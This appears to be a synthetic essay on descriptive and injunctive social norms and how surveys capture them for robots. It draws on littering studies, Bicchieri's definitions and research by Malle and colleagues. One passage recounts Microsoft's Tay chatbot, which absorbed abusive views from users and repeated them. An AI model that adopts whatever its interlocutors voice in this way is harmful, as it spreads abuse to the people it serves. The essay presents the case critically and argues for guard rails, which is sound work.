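# Descriptive and injunctive norms in surveys that teach robots social norms

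## What people do, what they approve of and what they expect of one another

Social norms are informal rules, not backed by law, that people in a group follow and hold one another to. In a staff cafeteria, for example, people line up for coffee, and many put milk in it. They return their trays to a rack after eating and don't help themselves from a stranger's plate. A robot that clears tables there will annoy people if it doesn't know which trays it may take, where it should wait and whom it should not interrupt.

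Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that no human community can exist without norms, and that a community of people and machines is unlikely to do better without them. A robot that joins a community therefore has to follow its norms, and to do that it needs some record of what they are.

Malle and colleagues give several reasons why watching people is not enough for a robot to learn norms. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. If nobody eats off a stranger's plate during a week of lunches, a robot can't tell whether the diners have a rule against it or have never thought of it. Popular behaviour can also reflect enjoyment rather than a norm. In their example, many people at the beach on a warm day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line answers to a norm. Open disapproval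 would reveal a norm, but people voice it least in societies where they comply most, which is where a designer would like a robot to learn. People also don't want a robot to learn the rules by breaking them. Malle and colleagues recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms, which the robot then corrects by watching and asking people, much as travellers ask the locals.

Asking people is one way to get that starting set, but their answers can be ambiguous. Someone who says "People here take their trays back" may be describing what people do or telling a newcomer what to do.

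### Practice and approval

The standard names for what people do and what they approve of come from social psychology. Critics had argued that the concept of a norm was too vague and contradictory to explain behaviour. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) replied that part of the problem was that the word had two meanings. They distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most people do in a situation, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of, and also called these the "is" and the "ought" of social norms.

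Descriptive and injunctive norms are thought to influence people through different motives. Someone who sees everybody do a thing concludes that it is probably sensible, and copying saves the trouble of working it out. This happens even where no moral question arises, as when passers-by look up at the sky because others are looking up. Approval and disapproval matter because people expect social rewards or punishments to follow. A new employee who sees everyone pick up cutlery before the hot food does the same because the order presumably makes sense. If she takes her tray back, it is partly because she doesn't want her colleagues to see her leave it.

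Cialdini and colleagues point out that the two meanings of "norm" are easy to confuse, because people often do what they approve of. Nearly everyone stands in the coffee queue and nearly everyone thinks one should, so a designer cannot tell from a count of the people in it which of these facts the robot has learned. The trays may be different, because on a busy day people may abandon them on half the tables even though the people in the room think it rude.

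When practice and approval differ like this, Cialdini and colleagues expect people to act on whichever they are paying attention to at the time. They report from five field studies on littering that behaviour shifted only in line with the norm in focus. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, an online teaching text, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that people litter according to the state of their surroundings, but also that a single piece of litter could be enough to lead people to litter, which the original theory did not predict. If Cialdini and colleagues are even roughly right, what a diner does with her tray depends partly on what she happens to notice, and is weak evidence of what she approves of.

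These definitions concern what most others do and approve of, but a person can respond only to her own impression of that. Later work in the same tradition defines both kinds of norm as perceptions. These perceptions can be wrong; for example, a diner may think that most of her colleagues leave their trays when most do not.

### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account of norms on people's beliefs about one another. She thinks behaviour alone cannot define a norm, because a shared standard of fairness would then be no different from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Beliefs about what people ought to do are not enough either, because people might not act on them.

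Her own definition, in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, concerns a behavioural rule *R*, a population *P* and a type of situation *S*. The situation has to be one in which people's interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating; game theorists call this a mixed-motive game. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

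1. Contingency: the person knows that *R* exists and that it applies to situations of type *S*.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to *R* in such situations on condition that
   - (a) she believes that a sufficiently large part of *P* conforms to *R* in them (empirical expectations), and either
   - (b) she believes that a sufficiently large part of *P* expects her to conform (normative expectations), or
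   - (b′) she believes that a sufficiently large part of *P* expects her to conform, prefers that she conform, and may sanction her behaviour (normative expectations with sanctions).

This definition differs from earlier ones in requiring a conditional preference. A diner's preference for returning her tray is conditional in Bicchieri's sense if believing that most of her colleagues left theirs, or that nobody expected her to return it, would make her prefer to leave it on the table. If she would return it regardless, she may be behaving well, but she is not following a social norm.

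People who meet both conditions are conditional followers of the rule. They follow it once they believe that enough others conform and expect the same of them. A social norm can therefore exist in a population that is not following it. Bicchieri takes an example from Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have to repay, and hunted alone to escape the duty to share a catch with anyone they met. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no rule about sharing, although the rule explained much of what they did.

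"Sufficiently large" is deliberately left without a number. How much deviance a norm can survive is an empirical question, and people differ in how many others must conform before they will. Each person only needs to believe that her own threshold has been met.

Conditions (b) and (b′) are both included because people also differ in why they comply. Some comply simply because they think others' expectations are legitimate. Others comply because they fear punishment or want to please, so they need the possibility of a sanction, positive or negative. Condition (b′) does not require that anybody actually punish a breach, only that enough people might be able and willing to. In an empty cafeteria, a diner who clears her table only to avoid disapproving looks no longer has a reason to do so, but one who thinks the expectation is legitimate still does.

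Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes the choice people face. In the cafeteria version, two people share a table and each can clear up or walk off. A narrowly self-interested person ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as the other clearing up alone, both clearing up, neither clearing up, and clearing up alone herself. Walking off is then better for her whatever the other does. A norm follower whose expectations are met ranks the outcomes as both clearing up, neither clearing up, the other clearing up alone, and clearing up alone herself. Her best move is then to do whatever she expects the other to do. The norm has turned a conflict of interests into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and the two people's expectations determine which one occurs.

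"Expects", in condition (b), can mean that others predict I will conform, because I always have, or that they think I am obliged to. Bicchieri allows for both readings. Guala's (2017) *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild* traces how obligation entered her definition. In 1993 it mentioned only what people do, prefer and believe that others do. By 2017 she was writing that people must believe that most of their reference network (roughly, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them) both conform and think they ought to. The same ambiguity can affect survey answers. Someone may answer yes to "Do people here expect you to take your tray back?" and mean only that others predict she will, because she always does.

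Guala also doubts that expectations do much to guide everyday behavior. Someone who sees a line in front of a desk joins it without wondering what the others would think, and begins to wonder only when somebody pushes in. Bicchieri likewise holds that compliance is often automatic and that people become aware of the beliefs behind it mainly when something challenges them. She offers her definition as a "rational reconstruction". Survey respondents may therefore be reporting on beliefs they have seldom thought about.

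### Habits, fashions, conventions and morals

Bicchieri uses these conditions to distinguish behaviours that look much the same from outside. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter. Each of them expects the others to, and would say that the others expect it of her, but these expectations don't affect her decision because she would be cold without a coat, so Bicchieri classes the behaviour as a collective habit. People who hold moral rules also have reasons that do not depend on what others do or expect. Bicchieri's example is the refusal to kill people one deeply dislikes, which she thinks most of us would keep to even in a world without laws, though she grants in a footnote that such commitments can give way where violence becomes part of everyday life. On her view, a rule is moral or social depending on people's attitude to it, so a rule about trays could be a social norm for one diner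 and a matter of conscience for her neighbour.

Bicchieri uses the term "descriptive norm" for cases in which people care what others do but feel no duty to join in. She takes the term from Cialdini and colleagues and gives it a narrower meaning. In her sense, a descriptive norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it on condition that enough others do. Normative expectations play no part. Fashions are the typical case. She writes that most women would not have started wearing the miniskirt without the sense that it was "in". Nobody blames a person who ignores a fashion. Wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh is a descriptive norm in Cialdini's broad sense, because most people do it, but not in Bicchieri's, because nobody does it on account of what others wear. In this report, "descriptive norm" has the broad sense of common practice unless Bicchieri's name is attached.

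Bicchieri defines a convention as a descriptive norm that people follow in a situation where anyone who departs from it alone does strictly worse. For example, traders on a stock exchange floor signal with their fingers how many shares they want. Nobody would reproach a trader who made up her own signals, but she would fail to trade. When breaking a convention harms other people, as reckless driving does, people condemn it, and the convention starts to become a social norm.

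| Kind of rule | Does a person's preference depend on what others do? | Does it depend on what others expect of her? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective habit | No | No | Coats in winter |
| Descriptive norm (narrow sense) | Yes | No | A new fashion |
| Convention | Yes | No, though the expectations are mutual | Traders' hand signals |
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Returning a favour |
| Moral rule | No | No | Not taking a life |

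Bicchieri acknowledges that the boundaries are blurred in real life, and the same practice can belong in different rows for different groups. Informal dress on a Friday is a fashion for the office workers at one firm. For teenage members of a Los Angeles gang, a dress code is a sign of loyalty, and the gang punishes anyone who departs from it. A photograph of either group would show only that its members dress alike.

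### Whose approval

Cialdini's injunctive norm is what a person perceives those around her to approve of. The terms "descriptive" and "injunctive" do not cover what she herself thinks is right. Bicchieri's account separates her own view from the views she attributes to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, substantially revised 2023) calls a person's belief that people ought to do something a personal normative belief, and her belief about what others believe ought to be done a normative expectation.

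What people approve of can be the opposite of what they think others approve of, even across a whole group. Bicchieri describes a community in which many women dislike wearing a veil and do not think that one ought to wear it. Each wears one because she believes the others think she should, and each takes the others' veils as proof that they do. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The veil would seem to have no support in a survey that asked these women what they approve of, but a great deal in one that asked what they think others approve of.

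The evidence is mixed on whether people's conduct is more closely related to what they personally think right or to what they think others expect of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Warner and DeFleur's 1969 finding that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people thought society wanted of them, and less on what they personally thought right. It adds that many studies of attitudes did not separate the two kinds of belief. There is therefore reason for surveys to record both.

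The accounts also disagree over how practice and approval are related. Cialdini's two norms can conflict, as when people leave their trays but disapprove of doing so. Bicchieri requires both expectations before anyone has a reason to follow a social norm. If a diner sees that nobody returns a tray, believing that they all think she should return hers will not lead her to do it. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leave practice out of the definition. For them a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. The tray rule can then fully count as a norm in a cafeteria where hardly anyone follows it, while on Bicchieri's view it is at most a norm that people are not following.

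### A definition for robots

Malle and colleagues draw on both Cialdini and Bicchieri and want a definition that a programmer can use. Their working definition treats a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform a type of action in a given context, provided that enough individuals in a community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. Sanctions often follow a violation, but they are not part of the definition, since a community might follow a norm so well that it never needs them.

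In their example, many people take milk in coffee but do not demand it of each other, so taking milk is a widespread preference, not a norm. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm because people would expect it of one another. A robot that recorded only how often people do each could not distinguish the preference from the norm.

Taking milk counts as something different in each of the other vocabularies. In Cialdini's terms, it is a descriptive norm wherever most people do it, with no accompanying injunctive norm. In Bicchieri's terms, it would ordinarily be a collective habit, since people take milk for the taste. It would be a descriptive norm in her sense only if they took it because others did. For Malle and colleagues, it is not a norm at all. All of these researchers can agree on what people do in the cafeteria and still answer a question about its "norms" differently, and so can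 survey respondents.

Both the type of norm and the strength of the demand matter for robots. Malle and colleagues name three types: prescriptions (what one should do), prohibitions (what one should not do) and permissions (what one may do). English speakers can express degrees of demand by calling an action "suggested" or "required", "frowned upon" or "forbidden", and in the researchers' preliminary work people largely agreed on how to order such phrases by strength. Demand usually rises with prevalence, but neither is a reliable measure of the other. When a community's norms are changing, strong demand can persist while fewer people comply. People may also follow a modestly demanded rule almost without exception because doing so benefits them.

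The definition is simpler than Bicchieri's in that a norm can exist without anyone holding beliefs about what others do or think. Its two conditions concern what members of the community do and demand. A person has a norm in mind if they know that both conditions hold, and complies with it if they follow the instruction because the conditions hold. By that standard, a robot that queues because a designer wrote "queue" into its code behaves in line with a norm but does not comply with it.

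### Four things to measure

Taken together, these accounts leave a survey designer with four quantities that can vary independently. For the trays in the cafeteria they are:

| Quantity | In the cafeteria |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How many diners take their trays back? |
| Empirical expectation | How many does a diner think take theirs back? |
| Personal normative belief | Does she think that diners ought to? |
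| Normative expectation | Does she think that the others believe diners ought to? |

In the broad sense, a descriptive norm is how common a behaviour is in a group, which Malle and colleagues call prevalence. Empirical expectations are people's estimates of how common the behaviour is, and they can be far off. Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

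The injunctive norm splits in the same way. The diners' personal normative beliefs, added up, show what they approve of. Their normative expectations show what they think other diners approve of, which is closer to what Cialdini and colleagues meant by the term. The two totals agree if diners judge each other's views correctly, and a designer could then use either, but nobody knows in advance whether that is true of a given cafeteria.

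All four quantities are likely to be high for the queue. For the milk, behaviour and empirical expectation are high, but hardly anyone holds a normative view or thinks others do. For the trays, almost any combination is possible. Suppose that most diners leave their trays on the table, most think this is wrong, and each assumes the others don't mind. Even if every respondent answered truthfully, what a robot learned would depend on which question its designers asked. If they asked what people do, it would learn that trays stay on tables. If they asked what people ought to do, it would learn that trays go back to the rack. If they asked what others think people ought to do, it would learn that there is no rule.

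None of the four is a conditional preference, which is a fact about how a diner's wishes would change if her expectations did. Establishing one requires knowing whether she would stop returning her tray if she learned that her colleagues had stopped or no longer cared.

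## Deciding which kind of norm a robot needs

Few designers will be able to measure all four quantities everywhere a robot works, so they must decide which ones the robot's job requires. The choice matters because common practice and approval do not always influence people in the same direction. When researchers separated the two in experiments, people's behavior changed depending on which kind of norm they were presented with.

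### Litter, stolen wood and shared money

Cialdini and colleagues ran the first of their five littering studies in the parking garage of a university hospital. They alternated between a clean floor and one littered with handbills, cigarette butts and paper cups, and tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. There were no bins, so each of the 139 drivers had to take the handbill along or drop it. On the littered floor 41% dropped it, and on the clean floor 11%. Some drivers had just seen an accomplice of the researchers drop a handbill, which made them look at the floor. Among these drivers the gap was wider, with 54% littering on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one. Among drivers who saw the accomplice simply walk by, the figures were 32% and 14%.

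Most people disapprove of littering whether a floor is clean or dirty. The conditions differed in the evidence of what other people did. The 6% is surprising, because drivers who merely copied the accomplice would have littered more on the clean floor too. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill drew attention to a floor that everybody else had kept clean. But the drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant, so they tried again with 358 visitors on a path in an amusement park. The littering rate was 18% on a clean path, 10% when a single handbill lay on it and around 40% on the most littered paths. The drop with one handbill was again not significant. It was significant in a women's dormitory, where 484 residents found a flier in their mailboxes and the single piece of litter was a hollowed-out end of watermelon. The rate there was 10.7% on a clean floor, 3.6% next to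 the watermelon and 26.7% on a floor covered in rubbish. The 2021 replication mentioned in FORRT's *Social Norms* called this effect into question.

A windy day in the garage gave the researchers an idea for testing approval. The wind had blown their litter into a line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and hardly anybody littered. In their next study, 127 visitors saw the same amount of litter, either scattered or swept into three piles. The piles were a sign that somebody minded the litter. When the litter was scattered, seeing the accomplice drop a handbill raised littering from 33% to 45%. When it was in piles, the same act lowered littering from 29% to 18%. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

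Cialdini and colleagues concede that visitors may simply have disliked a person who would drop paper beside a swept pile. Their fifth study therefore had no litterer. Instead, handbills on cars outside a library reminded drivers of norms more or less closely related to the one against littering, such as recycling and voting. They report that behavior again varied with the norm brought to people's attention. In three later experiments with a total of 552 adults, Cialdini and colleagues found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to norms.

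Messages about norms can also work against their purpose. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, studied Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking an estimated ton or more of fossilised wood every month. The park had put up signs lamenting the loss of 14 tons a year, and the researchers suspected that such signs taught visitors that stealing was normal. Over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors, they put one of four signs at the start of each of three paths, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path, and counted how many were missing after two hours.

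| What the sign conveyed | Main wording | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| A request, worded negatively | "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 1.67% |
| A request, worded positively | "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 5.33% |
| Past practice, worded negatively | "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | 7.92% |
| Past practice, worded positively | "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | 5.00% |

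The sign that most resembled the park's own did worst. But the percentages come from small counts, 5 of 300 pieces for the best sign and 19 of 240 for the worst, and one visitor could have taken several pieces. Cialdini and colleagues also compared the signs only with one another, so the figures don't show how much wood visitors would have taken from a path without a sign. The signs they classed as injunctive carried a request and did not tell visitors what other visitors approved of. The one that worked best also had a picture of a thief's hand behind a red bar.

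Bicchieri and Xiao's (2009) *Do the Right Thing* tested what people do when common practice and approval conflict. It used a dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The experiment shifted what dictators expected other dictators to do, and what they believed others thought right, towards either fairness or selfishness. When the two conflicted, dictators' choices followed what they expected other dictators to do. Their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis took those expectations into account.

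Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) argue in *Nudging with Care* that this happens because being fair, like following most social norms, means giving something up, and people who see that others don't bother no longer feel obliged to. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from the park, since each visitor there read only one sign, and no sign combined a request with the news that many people steal. But it means a designer can't assume that people who know what others approve of will follow that rather than what others do.

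### Predicting people

A robot that has to predict what people will do needs to know what people usually do. Few drivers in the hospital garage would have defended littering, yet more than half of those who saw the accomplice litter on the dirty floor littered too. Bicchieri and Dimant describe two communities whose members are equally convinced that others disapprove of bribery, though bribes are rare in the first and common in the second. Bicchieri and Dimant expect people in the second community to offer more bribes. A robot that knew only about the disapproval would predict the same behavior in both.

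Counting how often people do something is not enough to predict their behavior either. A robot that had learned from the first study that 41% of drivers litter on a dirty floor would have greatly overestimated littering among the visitors who saw a handbill fall beside the swept piles. Knowing what people approve of improves a forecast when something in the scene reminds them of that approval.

Predicting what people will do after a change is harder, because it depends on why they do what they do. Bicchieri and Dimant give child marriage as an example. Parents may marry off their daughters young because they think it a moral duty, because they fear that an unmarried girl will be raped, or because they believe that other families do it and expect it of them. The practice looks the same in each case, but news that other families had stopped would probably change it only in the last. A robot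 doesn't need to know people's reasons for everyday tasks such as steering a trolley through a lunch crowd, but a designer does need to know them to predict whether diners will still return their trays after half of them have stopped.

### Coordinating with people

When two people approach each other in a corridor, both want to get past, and neither cares much on which side. A robot there only needs to know which side people usually pass on, not which side they think is right. Bicchieri and Dimant cite 3 September 1967, when Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Driving on the left stopped being the norm as soon as drivers expected others to keep right, and any preference they still had for the left was no reason to drive there.

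One can argue that copying common practice is also enough for fitting in more generally. Most of what people do in a cafeteria is both sensible and acceptable there, so a newcomer who copies the others will seldom go far wrong. Practice is also easier to observe than approval, and people infer approval from it. According to Bicchieri and Dimant, someone who learns that most people in a situation don't lie will usually conclude that most people disapprove of lying, while someone who learns that most people disapprove of lying is less likely to conclude that most people are honest. On this view, a robot that copied common practice would be making the same inference as people, and would be right about as often.

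A robot can rely on descriptive norms alone only as long as nobody's interests conflict. Everyone in a queue would rather be at the front, and the queue survives because people object to pushing in. A robot that had learned queuing only as a pattern of movement would have no reason to stay in line if it found a shorter way to the counter. Even in a corridor, a robot behaves badly if it follows the practice of keeping right when a man on crutches needs the wall on that side.

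### Limiting what the robot does

A robot that delivers parcels to the hospital garage should not drop their wrapping on the floor, even though 41% of drivers would. People's approval or disapproval seems to determine what a robot must not do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that norms function to make people accountable to one another, and that this accountability distinguishes norms from other social practices. Diners who merely happen to sit by the windows cannot blame a colleague for sitting elsewhere, but if they hold one another to clearing the table, they can blame her for leaving it dirty, and it would be odd if the robot were exempt.

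When many people break a norm, that also excuses a robot less than it excuses a person. People are more willing to follow a social norm when others do, partly because following it means giving something up, and they don't want to be the only ones making the sacrifice. A robot that returns its tray while everyone else leaves theirs loses nothing it cares about. If so, the finding that players in dictator games follow other dictators helps to predict people's behavior but doesn't justify selfishness in a robot.

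Malle and colleagues, whose definition of a norm requires both prevalence and demand, would object that a rule people approve of but don't follow may have no force. Suppose everyone in the cafeteria agrees that people should walk round the food counter clockwise, but nobody has done so for years. A robot that walked clockwise would meet every diner head on. People can easily express approval in a survey, but following a rule shows that they take it seriously enough to put up with its inconvenience. Bicchieri and Dimant take the same side, arguing that telling people what most others approve of would not be enough to make them act on it.

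This last point is about motivation, and a robot doesn't need to be motivated in that way. The clockwise rule is a better argument, but it applies only to rules that do no good unless others follow them too. A rule against taking food from strangers' plates protects a stranger even if only the robot follows it. For rules like this, a designer can rely on approval alone. For rules about who goes where and in what order, the designer also needs to know whether anyone follows them.

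### Correcting others

A mistake about a norm does more harm when a robot corrects people. If a robot has wrongly learned that diners must not sit on the window ledge, and so never puts anything there, hardly anyone will notice. If it tells a diner to get off the ledge, it has rebuked someone who did nothing wrong. A robot that corrects people therefore needs data on both what people approve of and what they do, because a rebuke is unfair if nobody in the room follows the rule and baseless if nobody minds when it is broken.

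Some researchers would look first at whom the community corrects. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by Gillian Hadfield, one of its authors, and Barry Weingast. In this view, a group sorts almost all behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and the sorting lasts because members punish or exclude people who don't keep to it. Norms are the stable patterns that result. Enforcement can keep almost any arbitrary rule in place, so norms include what Wynn and colleagues call "silly rules", such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which don't improve anyone's material welfare.

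Learning norms from sanctions has several advantages. A robot might learn that a certain office frowns on brown shoes from how people there treat a man who wears them, but not from a general principle or from training on text from other offices. Sanctions also distinguish norms from common habits, since people glare at someone who pushes into a queue and ignore someone who takes her coffee black. Because norms change quickly and differ between groups, a record of who gets into trouble now may be more useful than a survey from last year. A robot that corrected diners only for what they correct in one another would not be adding rules of its own.

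Sanctions can be hard to interpret. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawing help, which don't reveal which rule someone has broken. If colleagues stop sitting with a new employee at lunch, the cause may be what he does with his trays or what he talks about. When a simulated community punished newcomers in this way, the language models that Wynn and colleagues tested learned the rules poorly. Sanctions may also reflect who has power more than what the group thinks. A supervisor who scolds people for talking at lunch may be enforcing a rule that nobody else supports. Sanctions are still good evidence that people care about a rule, but a lack of them is poor evidence that people don't, because there is hardly anything to punish where nearly everyone complies.

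A robot that corrects people has to choose its words as well as its rules, and the right words depend on what most people do. The signs in the Petrified Forest suggest that it should ask people not to leave their trays and shouldn't mention how many others do. Where most people behave well, saying so can persuade others to do the same. Bicchieri and Dimant cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues (2008), in which many hotel guests reused their towels after reading that most other guests did, while an environmental appeal had no effect. They also cite Schultz and colleagues (2007), who told households how their electricity use compared with that of others nearby. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. When the researchers also showed approval of low use with a smiling face and disapproval of high use with a frowning one, heavy users still cut back and light users kept their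 use steady.

Telling people only what they should do can also backfire. Bicchieri and Dimant give the example of schoolteachers, about a quarter of whom are absent on a given day in India and about a fifth in Bangladesh. Telling them that they ought to turn up may suggest that most don't. Bicchieri and Dimant think it would be much more powerful to say that at least three in four teachers turn up.

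People can also interpret information about what others do in ways that suit themselves. In an experiment that Bicchieri and Dimant report, participants rolled a die in private and could lie about the result. Beforehand, some of them judged whether most earlier participants had lied. Of those who did not yet know they would have a chance to lie, 47.2% thought that most had, compared with 62.8% of those who did know. The researchers found no such shift when participants judged whether most people approved of lying. A robot that mentions what others do should therefore say exactly whom it means and give a figure that leaves little room for interpretation. A diner who would rather leave her tray behind will find it harder to misread what her colleagues think of doing so.

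### When a community approves of the wrong thing

Even a careful measure of approval only describes a community. If 80% of diners think something is wrong, that doesn't show that it is wrong, any more than 80% of them doing it would show that it is right. Suppose that in one cafeteria the office staff approve of a rule that the cleaners must eat at separate tables. The cleaners have learned to comply, and anyone who sits in the wrong place gets stared at. Practice, approval and sanctions all support the rule, so it is a norm on every account so far. Such rules may not disappear on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are harmful or inefficient, including norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and cites Bicchieri's observation that corruption can survive even when it brings a society close to collapse.

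Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that systems that learn norms from people need moral guard rails. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down the same day, after it had picked up abusive views from the people who talked to it. Olson argues that if a system learns what ought to be done only from people's statements and reactions, its moral beliefs are correct only when its data happen to be good, and bad data would have taught it the opposite just as easily. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. To reduce it, Olson wants the system to check what it learns against a small set of basic moral principles that no amount of data can overwrite.

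For every norm it learns from people, the system would look for a justification that leads back to one of these principles or to another norm it has already justified. Olson calls this the norm grounding problem. Conventions will fail the check, and he thinks they should. No first principle supports wearing a business suit to a meeting, so the only possible evidence for the rule is what other people think, and the system can go on learning such rules from them. When a Twitter user announces that some group of people deserves hatred, however, the system should find that this moral claim contradicts a principle and reject it. The statement is still useful as evidence about its author. Olson uses the data only to learn what a population thinks should be done, not to decide what the system itself should think.

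The separate tables would fail this test on any principle of equal human worth, while a rule about which rack to use for trays would be left alone as a convention. Olson thinks Kant, several religious traditions and psychological research on how children come to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones are all viable places to start, and he does not commit to one list of principles. He also considers training a statistical model on carefully chosen moral examples before letting it learn from the world, but rejects this because later examples could override the earlier ones, and somebody could feed a machine millions of hostile examples in a short time.

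Olson himself raises the objection that someone has to write the principles down, so the system would still be following people's opinions, and the designers would merely have a higher status than everyone else. He replies that the principles should be very abstract and therefore depend less on the outlook of any one society, but he does not claim to have answered the objection. The more abstract a principle is, however, the fewer cases it settles. Olson admits that a system needs a great deal of experience to work out what counts as harming someone, and people with the same principles often disagree about this. Guard rails of this kind seem best suited to flagrant cases, such as the separate tables, but many complaints about approval as a guide concern rules that contradict no principle at all.

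One complaint is that a majority's approval may only reflect its own habits. If most people in a cafeteria think it bad manners to eat with the hands, a robot that learns this norm might push a woman whose family has always eaten that way to use a fork. A designer could have the robot act only on rules that nearly everyone, say 95%, accepts. That would protect her if enough people ate as she does, but not if she were the only one, and the cleaners might be too few to bring agreement on the separate tables below 95%. It would be better to ask the people a rule burdens most, and to give their objections more weight than their share of the population.

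Diners who misjudge one another's views, as the veiled women did, may also say they approve of the separate tables when they don't. Anonymous answers would help to expose this. But the mistake may get worse if the robot is put in the cafeteria before the survey, because a machine that directs cleaners to their tables looks like proof that everyone agrees. Even sincere answers may come from habit, as when staff who believe in equality say without much thought that the cleaners should be served last. A group discussion in which people have to give reasons for a rule would reveal more of this than a questionnaire.

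What people approve of also changes. In early 2020 it was rude in many places to refuse a handshake, and a few weeks later it was rude to offer one. Regular updates are the usual remedy, but the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. A robot that corrects them will be enforcing the old norm while a new one is replacing it.

Finally, some rules have majority approval but protect only the person who breaks them. Most diners might welcome a robot that commented on a colleague's third dessert, but she could fairly object that what she eats is her own business. A designer could avoid this problem by letting the robot correct only conduct that affects other people, while still letting it follow local manners itself.

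Designers still have reason to keep unjust rules in the robot's record. Without the rule about separate tables, the robot would misjudge where people were about to sit and how they would react to a cleaner who sat with the office staff. Olson's distinction lets designers record the rule as a fact about the people in the room. The robot then uses the rule to predict their behavior, but neither obeys nor enforces it.

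## Which kind of norm existing robot surveys have captured

Researchers who survey people to teach robots social norms have seldom tried to measure what people do separately from what they approve of. Which of the two they captured depends on the exact question they asked, who answered it and in what role, and what they later called a norm.

### Pictures of everyday scenes

The most direct attempt to have people list their norms is *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, by Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021). They studied how people store norms in memory and how quickly the sight of a place activates them. They recruited 121 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 119. Each participant saw pictures of four places, either a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom, or a cave,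 a beach, a boardroom and a library. The researchers left out private places because they thought people were most likely to share norms in public ones.

Waiters and customers are supposed to do different things in a restaurant, so a sentence before each picture gave the participant a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this". Below the picture was one of three questions: "What are you supposed to do here?", "What are you allowed to do here?" or "What are you not allowed to do here?" Each participant answered the same question for all four places, with up to a minute per place to type as many answers as she could. Two coders then merged answers that meant the same, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk", but kept "serve customers" and "deliver food" separate because they could be different norms.

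Participants typed about six answers per picture, with fewer prohibitions (4.95) than prescriptions (6.37) or permissions (7.03). For each picture, Malle and colleagues calculated the share of participants who gave each answer, which they called community agreement. Agreement was often modest, ranging from 30% to 75% even for the five most common prescriptions and permissions.

Low agreement could mean that people disagree about the norms, or only that they can't type everything they know in a minute. To find out which, the researchers showed the same pictures to another 360 people. For each picture, participants answered yes or no to 14 actions, one at a time ("Are you supposed to do this here?"). Seven of the actions were common answers to that picture in the first study, and the other seven were common answers to other pictures.

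| Type of norm | Typed it unprompted (average for the ten most common answers) | Said yes to it (common answers to the same picture) | Said yes to it (common answers to other pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 37% | 95% | 51% |
| Permissions | 38% | 98% | 65% |
| Prohibitions | 27% | 83% | 68% |

Participants nearly always recognised norms that many of them would not have thought to type. But they also said yes readily, accepting half the prescriptions borrowed from other places. The figures for the right picture are probably a few points too high, because the researchers excluded 17 participants who had said yes to hardly any of these actions, assuming they had misunderstood the task or weren't cooperating.

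### What people were answering

All of these questions ask what one must, may or must not do, so the survey appears to have captured injunctive norms. Malle and colleagues repeated it with 120 people for each type of norm and half a minute per picture. They replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden" and asked for prescriptions in three ways, using "should", "obligated" and "required". The results for prescriptions followed the same pattern with all three words. Someone asked what she is required to do in a library is unlikely to answer with what people usually do there, so this is good evidence that the survey captured injunctive norms. However, the researchers describe the replication only briefly, and they call the pattern of results consistent without claiming that people listed the same actions under "required" as under "supposed to".

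They might well not have, because "supposed to" is a loose phrase. Visitors to a library are supposed to be quiet, and in some sense also to read, but they hold one another only to being quiet. A companion paper, *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), gives "putting on sunscreen" as an example of the answers collected and calls all such answers norms. Sunscreen is good advice for a beach, but few people would reproach a stranger for not wearing any. The researchers' own definition requires that members of a community demand the action of one another, so it is doubtful that wearing sunscreen is a norm.

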